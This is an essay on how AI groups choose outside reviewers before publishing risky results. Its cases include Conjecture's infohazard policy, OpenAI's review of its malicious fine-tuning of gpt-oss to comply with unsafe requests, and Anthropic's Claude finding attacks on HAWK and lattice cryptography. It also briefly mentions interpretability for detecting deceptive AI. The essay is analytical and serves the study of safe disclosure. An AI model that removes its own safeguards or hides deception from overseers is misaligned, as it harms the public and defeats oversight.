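# Choosing outside reviewers for AI publication decisions

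## Why ask people outside the group before publishing an AI result?

AI researchers usually post their papers online, often with code and sometimes with the model itself, and anyone may build on the work. A few results are risky even when they are correct, because someone could use them to do harm, or a company could use them to build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. A group with such a result faces a publication decision, which covers whether to release it, when, to whom and in how much detail. Before deciding, the group can consult an outside reviewer, a person or body outside the group who advises on whether or how to publish.

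Teams that work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, mostly want to make AI safer. If engineers could read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, they could check whether it was deceiving them. In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms in language models that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. The finding was about understanding models. But in 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers asking how much interpretability work should go public, reported that it had been a core motivation for two later papers on making models more capable, and that the papers' authors had confirmed this.

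This happens because people who understand a system better can usually improve it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists faster progress towards misaligned AI among the field's risks. It adds that the same tools for editing a model could be used to remove dangerous knowledge or to censor what it says. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed how to limit such risks as an unsolved question.

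Capability acceleration is how much publishing a result speeds up the development of more powerful AI, compared with not publishing it. If a rival lab would have found the same result three months later, publication brings it forward by only three months.

Acceleration is one kind of information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Two of Bostrom's subtypes are important here. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to cause harm because a capable reader can work out the details, so a team that withholds its code may still have given away the important part. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them.

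### From a private document to a conference paper

Publishing is not a single act. Hobbhahn and Chan list four steps, in order of rising effort and readership:

1. A private document, which the authors send to a few people they trust to keep it confidential. Newcomers to the field rarely see these.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, public websites where an unusually large share of readers care about AI safety.
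3. A preprint, a paper that authors put on a public server without waiting for peer review. Academics start to count the work as research at this point.
4. A conference paper, which brings standing among academics and the widest and most mixed readership.

The order of these steps is loose, since a forum post that goes viral can reach plenty of academics. The first step, sharing a result only with chosen people or organisations, is a form of limited circulation. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, split a release into its content, timing and distribution, so a team might publish a finding now and the code in six months, or never. They also point out that few labs release everything needed to rerun their systems, even when nobody is worried about harm.

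Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing by default. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, is probably hard enough to need many people building on each other's work, and newcomers can't do that if they never see it. Publishing also gives researchers and their organisations legitimacy, draws academics into the field, and makes authors more careful because strangers will check what they wrote. The risk is that a result will advance capabilities more than alignment, which Hobbhahn and Chan admit is often hard to predict. They recommend sharing work with a high potential to advance capabilities with a small trusted circle first, and publishing the rest widely. They expect foundational insights to be the riskier kind of work, and one more example of a known mechanism to carry very little risk.

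Somebody has to do the sorting, and by default it is the author.

### Why authors may misjudge their own results

The authors are not neutral judges of whether to publish, even though they know the work best, because papers bring them jobs, grants and reputation. They can also picture the benefit to safety much more easily than the harm. They have spent months thinking about the benefit and can probably name the people who will use the result, while any acceleration of AI progress would come through strangers, perhaps years later, and mixed up with many other causes. If a team holds a paper back by mistake, it can still publish the paper next month, but it can't undo a mistaken publication once people have read it.

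The problem gets worse when several groups hold similar results and each decides alone whether to publish, because the most optimistic group then decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even purely altruistic agents in that situation will act more often than is optimal.

There is little direct evidence that researchers underestimate the side effects of their own work, and hardly any of it concerns acceleration. The closest study, *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. But none considered them until a grant form or conference required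 it, or something had gone wrong. Several assumed that because their aims were good, any harms would be small. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful". Others assumed that the ethics board had considered the consequences, although such boards in the United States protect the people who take part in a study and may not review its effects on society.

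This fits the worry rather well, but the sample is small, and Do and colleagues had no independent measure of how much harm each project did. It was the interviewers who judged that the researchers "underestimated" the harm.

Authors' written self-assessments give further reason to ask outsiders. Authors rarely mention harm unprompted. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers and found that 98 did not mention possible negative effects. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, made a statement on broader impact compulsory. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) found that 90% of the roughly 1,900 papers included a statement, typically a paragraph. The statements used more positive words than negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call their word count a crude proxy. They also cite a survey of NeurIPS authors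 by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement and only 16% had asked anyone outside for help.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote a questionnaire for *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that makes authors look for ways their safety work might also advance general capabilities. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an interpretability paper, includes a completed copy. Asked for one way the work might hasten capabilities or catastrophe, it gives a "diffuse effect": people may worry less about deceptive AI and so race harder. The form requires only one way, so the answer doesn't prove that the team overlooked others, but it does show how little the form demands. NeurIPS now uses a checklist, and in its completed checklist *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls its own societal impact "negligible"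 while recognizing clear potential harms from its field. That may well be right, since most single papers matter little. But every team in the field could give the same answer in good faith, and then no team would ever hold anything back.

A related bias, authors' overestimation of their papers' chances of acceptance, has been measured better. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021 to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. The question mentioned that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions. The median estimate was 70%, while the actual acceptance rate was 25.8%. The survey covered how well reviewers would receive a paper, not its effects in the world, so it suggests only that authors view their own work generously.

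It is harder to judge who was right in the one well-documented argument about whether a piece of safety research sped up AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defended the work and offered a "wild" guess that his part in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. One commenter replied that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and owed most of its success to RLHF.

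The two then found that they had been counting different things. The $10 billion was 2–5% of total AI investment of $200–500 billion, a share Christiano was happy to accept. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter still thought that those dollars did several times as much damage as typical AI investment. Nobody can say who was right, but the exchange made their assumptions explicit. It took place years after the research was published.

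Safety researchers may also err in the other direction. Most of the computer scientists in the interview study had not thought about side effects, but people who work on AI risk think about them constantly, and some may exaggerate the importance of their own results. An outside reviewer could correct either mistake.

Hobbhahn and Chan advise researchers who are unsure about a project to ask someone more senior. They add that people on a first project without a mentor should not worry much, since such a project is very unlikely to do great harm. This advice is sensible, but it depends on authors feeling unsure, and those who underestimate the side effects of their work will not. A team that takes this bias seriously would need a rule that sends certain kinds of results to a reviewer however confident the authors are.

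### What the reviewer has to answer

Peer reviewers and the people who test AI companies' models mostly don't assess whether a result is safe to publish. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and interesting, but a paper can be dangerous because it is correct, since an information hazard consists of true information. Model evaluators test what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, but an interpretability paper may come with no new model to evaluate.

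An outside reviewer may face three separate questions. Is the result true? What would follow from releasing it? Is the trade worth it?

A good engineer with access to the data can check whether a result is true. This matters because a false result probably won't speed up AI development, although it may waste people's time. The reviewer also has to predict what publishing the result would do, including who would use it and how soon, how much it would help people working on safety, and whether others are about to find it anyway. Technical skill helps with this, but so does knowing what the large labs are working on, and the people who know that tend to work at those labs.

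The third is a value judgement. Let S be the safety progress that publication would bring and A the capability acceleration, both in weeks of the field's work. Let x be the number of weeks of safety progress that a reviewer would give up to avoid one week of acceleration. The reviewer should favour publishing when S > xA. Suppose two reviewers agree that S is 10 and A is 1, but one sets x at 3 and the other at 20. The first will favour publishing and the second will favour waiting, and studying the paper further won't resolve this because they disagree only about x.

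Disputes about openness often mix these levels. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most of them to beliefs about how likely misuse is, whether holding back would prevent it, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive, but they acknowledge that some people value openness for its own sake. A team that hears "don't publish" should find out which question the reviewer was answering, because "the main experiment is flawed" and "I would accept almost no acceleration" need different responses.

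### The case against reviewing safety research

Many safety researchers think most of this is unnecessary for work like theirs. Hobbhahn and Chan collected sharply conflicting opinions on the point, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave them one of the fullest sceptical answers. Nanda agrees that a team should think before it publishes, but considers the choice of what to research far more important, because if a result would do harm in public, the team should probably have worked on something else. He also argues that interpretability needs to become a large field, which means attracting academics who are excited about capabilities. He thinks it is worth checking whether a result directly helps capabilities. But he considers indirect effects, such as somebody later building on a basic insight, too hard to track, and says that trying to track them paralyses people. The essay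 *I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes the same complaint about the whole community, arguing that almost anything can be described as speeding up AI.

Simple arithmetic supports those who favor publishing safety research. Suppose that ten people work on capabilities for every one on safety, and that all are equally skilled. Even if the safety researchers switched to capabilities, they would add only about a tenth to that effort, so the accidental help they give now must be smaller. But if they stopped publishing, safety research might slow by half. The weak point is the assumption that a safety idea helps capabilities no more than an ordinary capabilities idea does, which the two sides dispute in the case of RLHF.

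Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that secrecy can also concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and countries, and Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise its value. But in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects one of the most common excuses for publishing, that somebody else would soon have done the same work. It holds that the harm from going first is much larger than it looks.

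These arguments are strong against a general policy of secrecy but weaker against asking for outside review, because a reviewer can approve publication. Nanda's own test is whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models, and a researcher at another organisation could probably apply it to most papers quickly. Usually the paper would then go out as planned, so the review is useful mainly in the rare case where it shouldn't. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to account for most of the consequences of research, so a team that has published five minor results without harm has learned very little about what will happen with a major one.

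## How have AI organisations chosen their reviewers so far?

The usual reviewer of an AI lab's results is another employee of the lab. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, described its practice in a comment that people were quoting by March 2023. He said Anthropic doesn't consider any research area safe to publish across the board. It evaluates each release by weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't tell who reviews the work, what makes a case difficult or how often reviewers decide against publication.

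Colleagues are convenient reviewers because they often have access already, so consulting them adds little risk of a leak, and they know the lab's unpublished work, which helps them judge whether a result would be news to a competitor. But they share an employer with the author, and the employer may have reasons besides preventing harm to keep results to itself. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, partly to keep rivals from benefiting. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several motives for keeping safety work inside a lab. Some concern information hazards, but a lab may also want to hide a safety technique that would cost too much to use or to avoid bad publicity, or it may lack the time to write the work up. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab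 is holding back a paper to prevent harm or to protect a product.

Outside review is rarer than internal review. Enough public documents exist to describe four cases, one each from Conjecture and OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Only Conjecture planned to give outsiders a vote on whether to publish, and there is no sign that they ever voted.

### Conjecture's list of trusted people

Conjecture started work in London in March 2022 and expected its safety research to turn up ways of making AI more capable. That July it published its rules for handling such findings, the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which put every project at one of three levels: secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation, and a public project with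 anyone.

Conjecture's rules covered only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. One example was code that trains networks faster. Another was the fact that Conjecture was interested in a speed-up somebody else had already published. Revealing that interest would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

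Conjecture's policy allowed a private project to become public only if every member of the project agreed and a "strong majority" of "external trusted sources" approved. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as these sources and was still waiting for them to confirm. All four had already commented on the policy.

At the time, Yudkowsky and Hubinger both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to study the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano, the RLHF researcher, had left OpenAI and ran another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Wentworth was an independent researcher. None of them worked for a company training the most powerful models, but Hubinger has since moved to Anthropic, and in 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. If Conjecture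 had kept using the same four reviewers, it would eventually have shown unpublished ideas for faster training to an employee of a much larger AI company. A list of individuals goes out of date whenever one of them changes jobs, and the policy had no step for checking this.

Conjecture also didn't define a strong majority, which among four people presumably means three, or set a deadline for replies. It didn't specify what the reviewers would see, either. Its staff were supposed to share private and secret information by word of mouth where possible, which would make it hard to review a technical result properly.

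Insiders also decided which cases reached the outsiders. The project lead and an "infohazard coordinator", Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, set each new project's secrecy level, and projects they initially marked as public never needed outside approval. However, Conjecture told staff to start any project as secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", and Leahy had to justify refusing a request for secrecy. This came close to making review automatic for risky work, although someone at Conjecture still had to notice the risk.

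The voting rule made it easier to withhold a result than to release it. A single project member could block publication, but a single outsider probably could not. The outsiders could stop a release that everyone at Conjecture wanted, but they could not force one.

The first commenters on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong welcomed the document but doubted that the procedure would work. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, expected consulting outsiders to be very slow, so that something Conjecture planned to finish in days would take months. Lightcone assumed that all external parties would be too slow and tried never to depend on them. The commenter suggested asking the outsiders to become official voters who promise to answer within, say, a month. This seems an easy fix, and it would also have forced Conjecture to find out who was willing to serve.

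The same commenter disliked the requirement for unanimity inside the company and preferred that one person own the decision, perhaps with a veto for any sufficiently large group. Another reader pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to get them all to agree to loosen the restrictions on it. The Lightcone commenter worried that Leahy alone would know every secret and so have nobody to talk to about the company's whole strategy. Another commenter asked for a report on how the policy was working after six months, but noted that the report might leak information.

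Four months later, the company did publish a general review of its work, *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). In it, Conjecture wrote that the policy was binding on all employees and that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one, though it knew of one that had done so privately. The retrospective mentions no outside vote. Conjecture also announced that it would publish faster and accept less polished work, except where the information was hazardous. Another version of the rules on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the strong-majority requirement but names no reviewers, although a later passage still relies on the list of "Trusted Sources" above.

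There is no public evidence that any of the four agreed to serve or voted. They may still have voted against publishing something, since that would leave no public trace. But a vote in favour would have led to a publication, and Conjecture had good reason to mention the vote, because it had posted the policy partly to encourage others to adopt one. Most likely Conjecture never used the rule, or asked people informally and didn't record it.

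### Contracted evaluators at OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI asked outsiders a much narrower question as it prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI therefore wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

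OpenAI's researchers retrained the model as an attacker might. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one version on web browsing and expert biology data, and another on hacking challenges. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning and reports that the retrained models scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had never released o3's weights, and o3 itself fell short of the level the company calls "High" capability. On biology tests, the retrained models scored about the same as the best existing open models, or slightly higher.

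These results depend on the quality of the attack, because clumsy retraining would make almost any model look safe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names the outsiders the company asked to check its method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data. They also saw test results from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had retrained in the same way, and had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

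OpenAI set tight limits on which of the reviewers' recommendations counted, according to METR's (2025) account of the review. A recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and it had to either draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add further tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not evaluate "the merits of releasing" the model's weights. The review therefore covered whether OpenAI's measurements were sound, and left OpenAI to judge the consequences of release and the trade-off.

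The review had some effect within those limits. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It ran new analyses, updated an old virology test and separated the questions the model had refused to answer from the ones it had got wrong.

The most interesting recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so whether a model counted as High might depend on that test alone. In response, OpenAI added training examples with deliberate errors in lab procedures and a new test whose questions weren't available online. It also reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overestimated their performance.

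OpenAI also printed its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted it to give the model several attempts on every test and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from a full rerun.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing the test would leave a major gap.
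- The third was to compare gpt-oss with closed models while counting the closed models' refusals as failures. OpenAI had found that its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little.

Readers may disagree with these replies, but at least they can see them, which is not true of the other three cases.

METR alone had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while the table in METR's account adds up to eight. The difference may come from an urgent recommendation to set out clear criteria for calling a model High, which METR regarded as only partly addressed. OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, the company replied that it had fixed thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. This matters more than the count because the reviewers could check how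 OpenAI took its measurements but not the threshold it compared them with. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made that comparison and concluded that the model stayed below High.

SecureBio also tested the retrained model. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the strongest open model, though R1-0528 had not been retrained in the same way. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had come out. OpenAI's own staff compared gpt-oss with those and concluded that it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This may well be correct, but it means the final assessment of what the release would add came from inside the company.

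METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the models. METR reports making one material edit at OpenAI's request, because it had described differences between the draft paper and the published one, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR says the edit changed none of its conclusions, but it removed detail that would have helped readers see what the review had changed. Some evaluators now have much closer access. For example, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has let METR staff work inside the company.

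### The designers of HAWK

Anthropic's two cases concern cryptography, where a researcher who breaks a system usually knows whom to tell. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that will remain secure against quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert scrutiny over two years.

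Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model found a symmetry in this grid that nobody had exploited and used it to halve the key's effective length. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and no one was using HAWK to protect real data.

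Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026. On 28 July it published the details, and by arrangement a notice went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, the computer security custom of warning the people responsible for a system about a flaw before making it public. Anthropic also asked academics to confirm its findings and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners.

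Asking a system's designers to review an attack on it leaves the author little choice of reviewer, so Anthropic couldn't pick sympathetic reviewers for its attack on HAWK. Designers also know their system better than almost anyone and have a strong motive to find a flaw in the attack. HAWK's designers didn't need to take much on trust, because the attack came with code that runs from start to finish.

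The other main result Anthropic released that day was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. The attack would need about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can check it by running it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Outside academics therefore had more to contribute to this result than to the first.

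Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme from the competition. HAWK can still be made secure, but only with longer keys, which would make it too inefficient to compete. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, took the news calmly and said the team had gone "one step too far" in its search for efficiency. Three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come close. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked on one possible attack with a colleague, thought only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

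Keeping the attack secret would therefore probably have gained very little time. The designers' circle was probably better placed than Anthropic to know this, although neither side has published what they discussed between June and July. Designers also stand to lose from publication and might press for delay or softer wording, but nothing suggests that HAWK's designers did.

This approach seems harder to apply to research that could accelerate AI capabilities. Someone who breaks a signature scheme can warn its designers, who can repair or withdraw it. If an interpretability result helps companies train more powerful models, the possible harm falls on everyone, and the companies that would use the result are also the ones best placed to act on an early warning. HAWK was also an easy case because it had no users to protect. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers would need a plan for when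 a model breaks a system that people depend on, and that academia, government and industry would all have to help make one.

### A panel of cryptographers

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several cryptographers results about lattice cryptography, the basis of the main new standards for protecting data against quantum computers. On 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

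On 28 November, The Guardian wrote about rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking. The next day, Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had made the group known in a post on X. Weis then said that the post was not meant as an announcement and that CIRG was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment. The group's website listed 21 members and a "forthcoming" statement, but did not explain how CIRG chooses incidents, how it publishes its findings or whether it has any formal authority.

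CIRG lists qualified researchers from universities including MIT, Stanford and EPFL, and from IBM Research and several companies. They serve in a personal capacity, and none gives Anthropic as an affiliation. But a panel with independent members can still depend on the author for its cases, and Anthropic decided who would see the results on 16 November. CIRG has not said whether those people then founded the group or already belonged to it, how many of the 21 members saw the results before release, or whether all of them approved the assessment.

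Some members had also helped to develop the cryptography that the new attack threatens. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research was on the teams that designed Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST turned into the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In 2010 Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert (another member) and Oded Regev introduced the Ring-LWE problem, and the attack applies to some versions of it. Daniele Micciancio did some of the earliest work on cryptography from structured lattices, the family that includes Kyber, Dilithium and Ring-LWE. Neither the assessment nor the list of members mentions these connections. Any cryptographer would know about them, but a reader at a bank or a government office might not.

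The cryptographers on the panel worked out what the results meant for systems in use. They didn't have to establish whether the mathematics was right because, according to *The Record*, in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), the proofs were machine-checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

This took expertise, because the main theorem sounds more alarming than it is. It describes a quantum algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice. For large n, that is far less time than cryptographers had believed an attacker would need. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks, and the computation the attack needs also rises steeply with the number of blocks. CIRG found that the new attack needs vastly more computation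 against the current standards than the best earlier attacks do. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The panel used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, and published this rough estimate without the full calculation. It expects others to improve the attack soon and considers it an open question whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards.

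The panel advised organisations to keep replacing their older encryption, since a quantum computer could break it with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to standardise more systems with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". A member whose design is the current standard gains nothing from that last recommendation, which is some evidence that loyalty to the standards didn't drive the assessment. The advice to continue the transition does suit the designers, but it also follows from the comparison of the resources each attack needs.

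CIRG also asked the labs to share which systems they tried and failed to break, and how much effort they put into each, because a failed attack by a strong model is evidence that a system is secure. A company might not think to publish its failures, and a panel from the affected field is well placed to make this sort of suggestion.

It is unclear whether the panel influenced the release. CIRG says it advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected, which assumes the break will be disclosed. The assessment does not mention whether Anthropic asked the cryptographers if it should publish, or whether it changed or withheld anything after hearing from them.

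### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who chose the reviewers | Who they were | What they saw | What power they had | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's policy, 2022 | Conjecture | Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth, if they agreed | Not specified | Publishing a private project needed a "strong majority" of them; no known vote | The rule and, in one version, the four names |
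| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | A draft paper, details of the training data, test results from o4-mini and a one-hour question session | Recommendations on method only | OpenAI's replies to the recommendations, and METR's account with OpenAI's approval |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | Nobody; the attack determined whom to tell | HAWK's designers | The attack, a month or more before release | No known say over release; they could repair or withdraw HAWK | The attack and the month of the warning, but not the discussions |
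| Lattice results, 2026 | Anthropic chose the first readers; CIRG has not explained how it chose its members | 21 cryptographers, of whom "several" saw the results on 16 November | The collection of results, two weeks before release | Advice; no known say over release | The assessment and the list of members, but no rules on selection or conflicts of interest |

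## What happens when a reviewer can gain from seeing the result?

No lab in the four cases above asked a direct competitor to review its result, although competitors are probably the people best able to judge capability acceleration. Suppose a team finds a way to train language models with 20% less computing power. Publishing the method will change little if the largest labs have already used it for a year, but it could speed all of them up if they haven't. A researcher at one of those labs knows which is true, while academics can only guess. The researcher can probably also tell whether a method that works on small models will work on large ones.

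But that researcher's employer would like the method. The employer might use what the reviewer saw, or the reviewer might bias the verdict in the employer's favor.

A reviewer can gain from seeing a result without being dishonest. A reviewer who has read that a method works can't forget it. At the next planning meeting, similar ideas will seem more promising, and the reviewer may not remember why. Reading about failed experiments also helps, because the reviewer's own team can avoid repeating them.

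Even an honest reviewer who works for a competitor may find it hard to explain a verdict. The most useful reply an author could get is "we have been doing this since March", but that would reveal the employer's secret. The author may get only "publish" or "don't publish", with no reasons to check.

### Which way a competitor's verdict leans

A competitor who has already read the full result as a reviewer has nothing more to learn from its publication, and may prefer that nobody else reads it. Competitors who haven't seen the result have more reason to favour publication, since it would let them read it.

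Suppose three labs are competing. Lab A has a result that gives six weeks of progress to any lab that can use it. Lab B reviews the result, and lab C knows nothing about it. B's gain is its own progress minus the average progress of A and C, so B cares only about its progress relative to theirs.

| What lab B has | B's gain if A holds the result back | B's gain if A publishes | Verdict that pays B |
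|---|---|---|---|
| The full method, which B secretly uses | 6 − (6 + 0)/2 = +3 weeks | 6 − (6 + 6)/2 = 0 | Hold it back |
| A summary with nothing B can use | 0 − (6 + 0)/2 = −3 weeks | 6 − (6 + 6)/2 = 0 | Publish |
| Its own unpublished version of the result | +3 weeks, and a chance to publish first | 0, and A gets the credit | Hold it back |

B's private lead in the first row is only over C, since A has the result anyway. If C did not exist, B would gain nothing from either verdict. With nine labs in C's position, B gains 5.4 weeks by holding the result back after a full reading, but loses just 0.6 weeks by doing so if it has seen only a summary. B's incentive to recommend secrecy after a full reading therefore grows with the number of competitors.

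Real reviewers are not purely self-interested, and many people at AI labs worry about the same risks as the author. But after reading the full method, a worried reviewer and a self-interested one would both recommend holding it back. A verdict against the reviewer's interest is more informative. A competitor that has read the full method gives up a lead by recommending publication, while one that has seen only a summary gives up access to the full result by recommending against it.

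The risk in the third row is the hardest to guard against, because the author usually doesn't know that the overlap exists and even a summary is enough to reveal it to the reviewer. Reviewers could lodge a dated, sealed description of their related unpublished work with a third party before they read anything. This would help settle later who had the idea first, though it wouldn't make the verdict fairer. Keeping a record of the advice would also make it awkward for a reviewer to call A's result too dangerous to publish and then publish the same thing.

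### How often reviewers misuse what they see

The evidence on misuse comes mostly from journals, where reviewers read unpublished work by people in their own field. After *Annals of Internal Medicine* rejected a study submitted by Michael Dansinger, a researcher at Tufts Medical Center, one of the reviewers published it in another journal. Retraction Watch's *4th retraction for peer reviewer who stole manuscript* reports that *Annals* recognised the reviewer among the co-authors of the copy and printed an open letter from Dansinger to him. McGarty (2017) reproduces parts of the letter, in which Dansinger says that the study took five years and that the reviewer replaced its authors' names with those of his own colleagues.

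Retraction Watch's *A stolen manuscript, part two* (2022) describes a reviewer who published a paper by the Iranian engineer Mina Mehregan under his own name. The Embassy of Good Science's *'I am really sorry'* recounts a case in which a reviewer sent a manuscript to a colleague with whom he was writing a review article, and parts of the manuscript turned up in the article.

All three reviewers copied text, which makes misuse easy to prove. If a lab borrowed a training method, there would be no matching paragraphs, and outsiders might never find out. The closest precedent is a dispute between two biotechnology companies. *Immunex Case Could Shake Up Peer-Review Process* (Seattle Times, 1996) reports that Cistron accused its rival Immunex of stealing the sequence of a gene that makes interleukin-1, an immune-system protein. Cistron alleged that Immunex's head of research had reviewed its manuscript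 for *Nature* in 1984, and that Immunex then used the sequence to win a patent. Cistron asked for $100 million. The trial was due to start twelve years after the alleged review, but the companies settled later that year, so no court ruled on the accusation.

Known thefts don't show how common misuse is. After the Dansinger case, *Annals* surveyed its own reviewers anonymously. *Misuse of Received Manuscripts by Peer Reviewers*, by Taichman, Jackson and colleagues, reports answers from 1,431 of the 3,275 people invited. Only 2% admitted using information from a manuscript for their own benefit before it was published. But 11% had shown manuscripts to colleagues without permission, and 13% said they agreed to review partly to learn what competitors were doing. Twelve percent had reviewed work by authors with whom they had a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias their verdict,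 and over a third of those reviewers had not told the editor.

These are shares of reviewers, many of whom had handled dozens of papers, so the risk to any one manuscript is lower. But more than half of those invited didn't reply, and nobody can report using an idea unconsciously. For a dangerous result, the 11% is more worrying than the 2%, because a colleague who is shown a manuscript hasn't promised to keep it confidential, and the author won't know they have seen it.

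The temptation to misuse an early look at a result depends on how much coming first is worth. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this in structural biology, where researchers upload each finished protein structure to a shared database that hides it from competitors until publication. They found 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either knew of the other's. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than it would have by winning, but it still received about 44% of the two papers' total.

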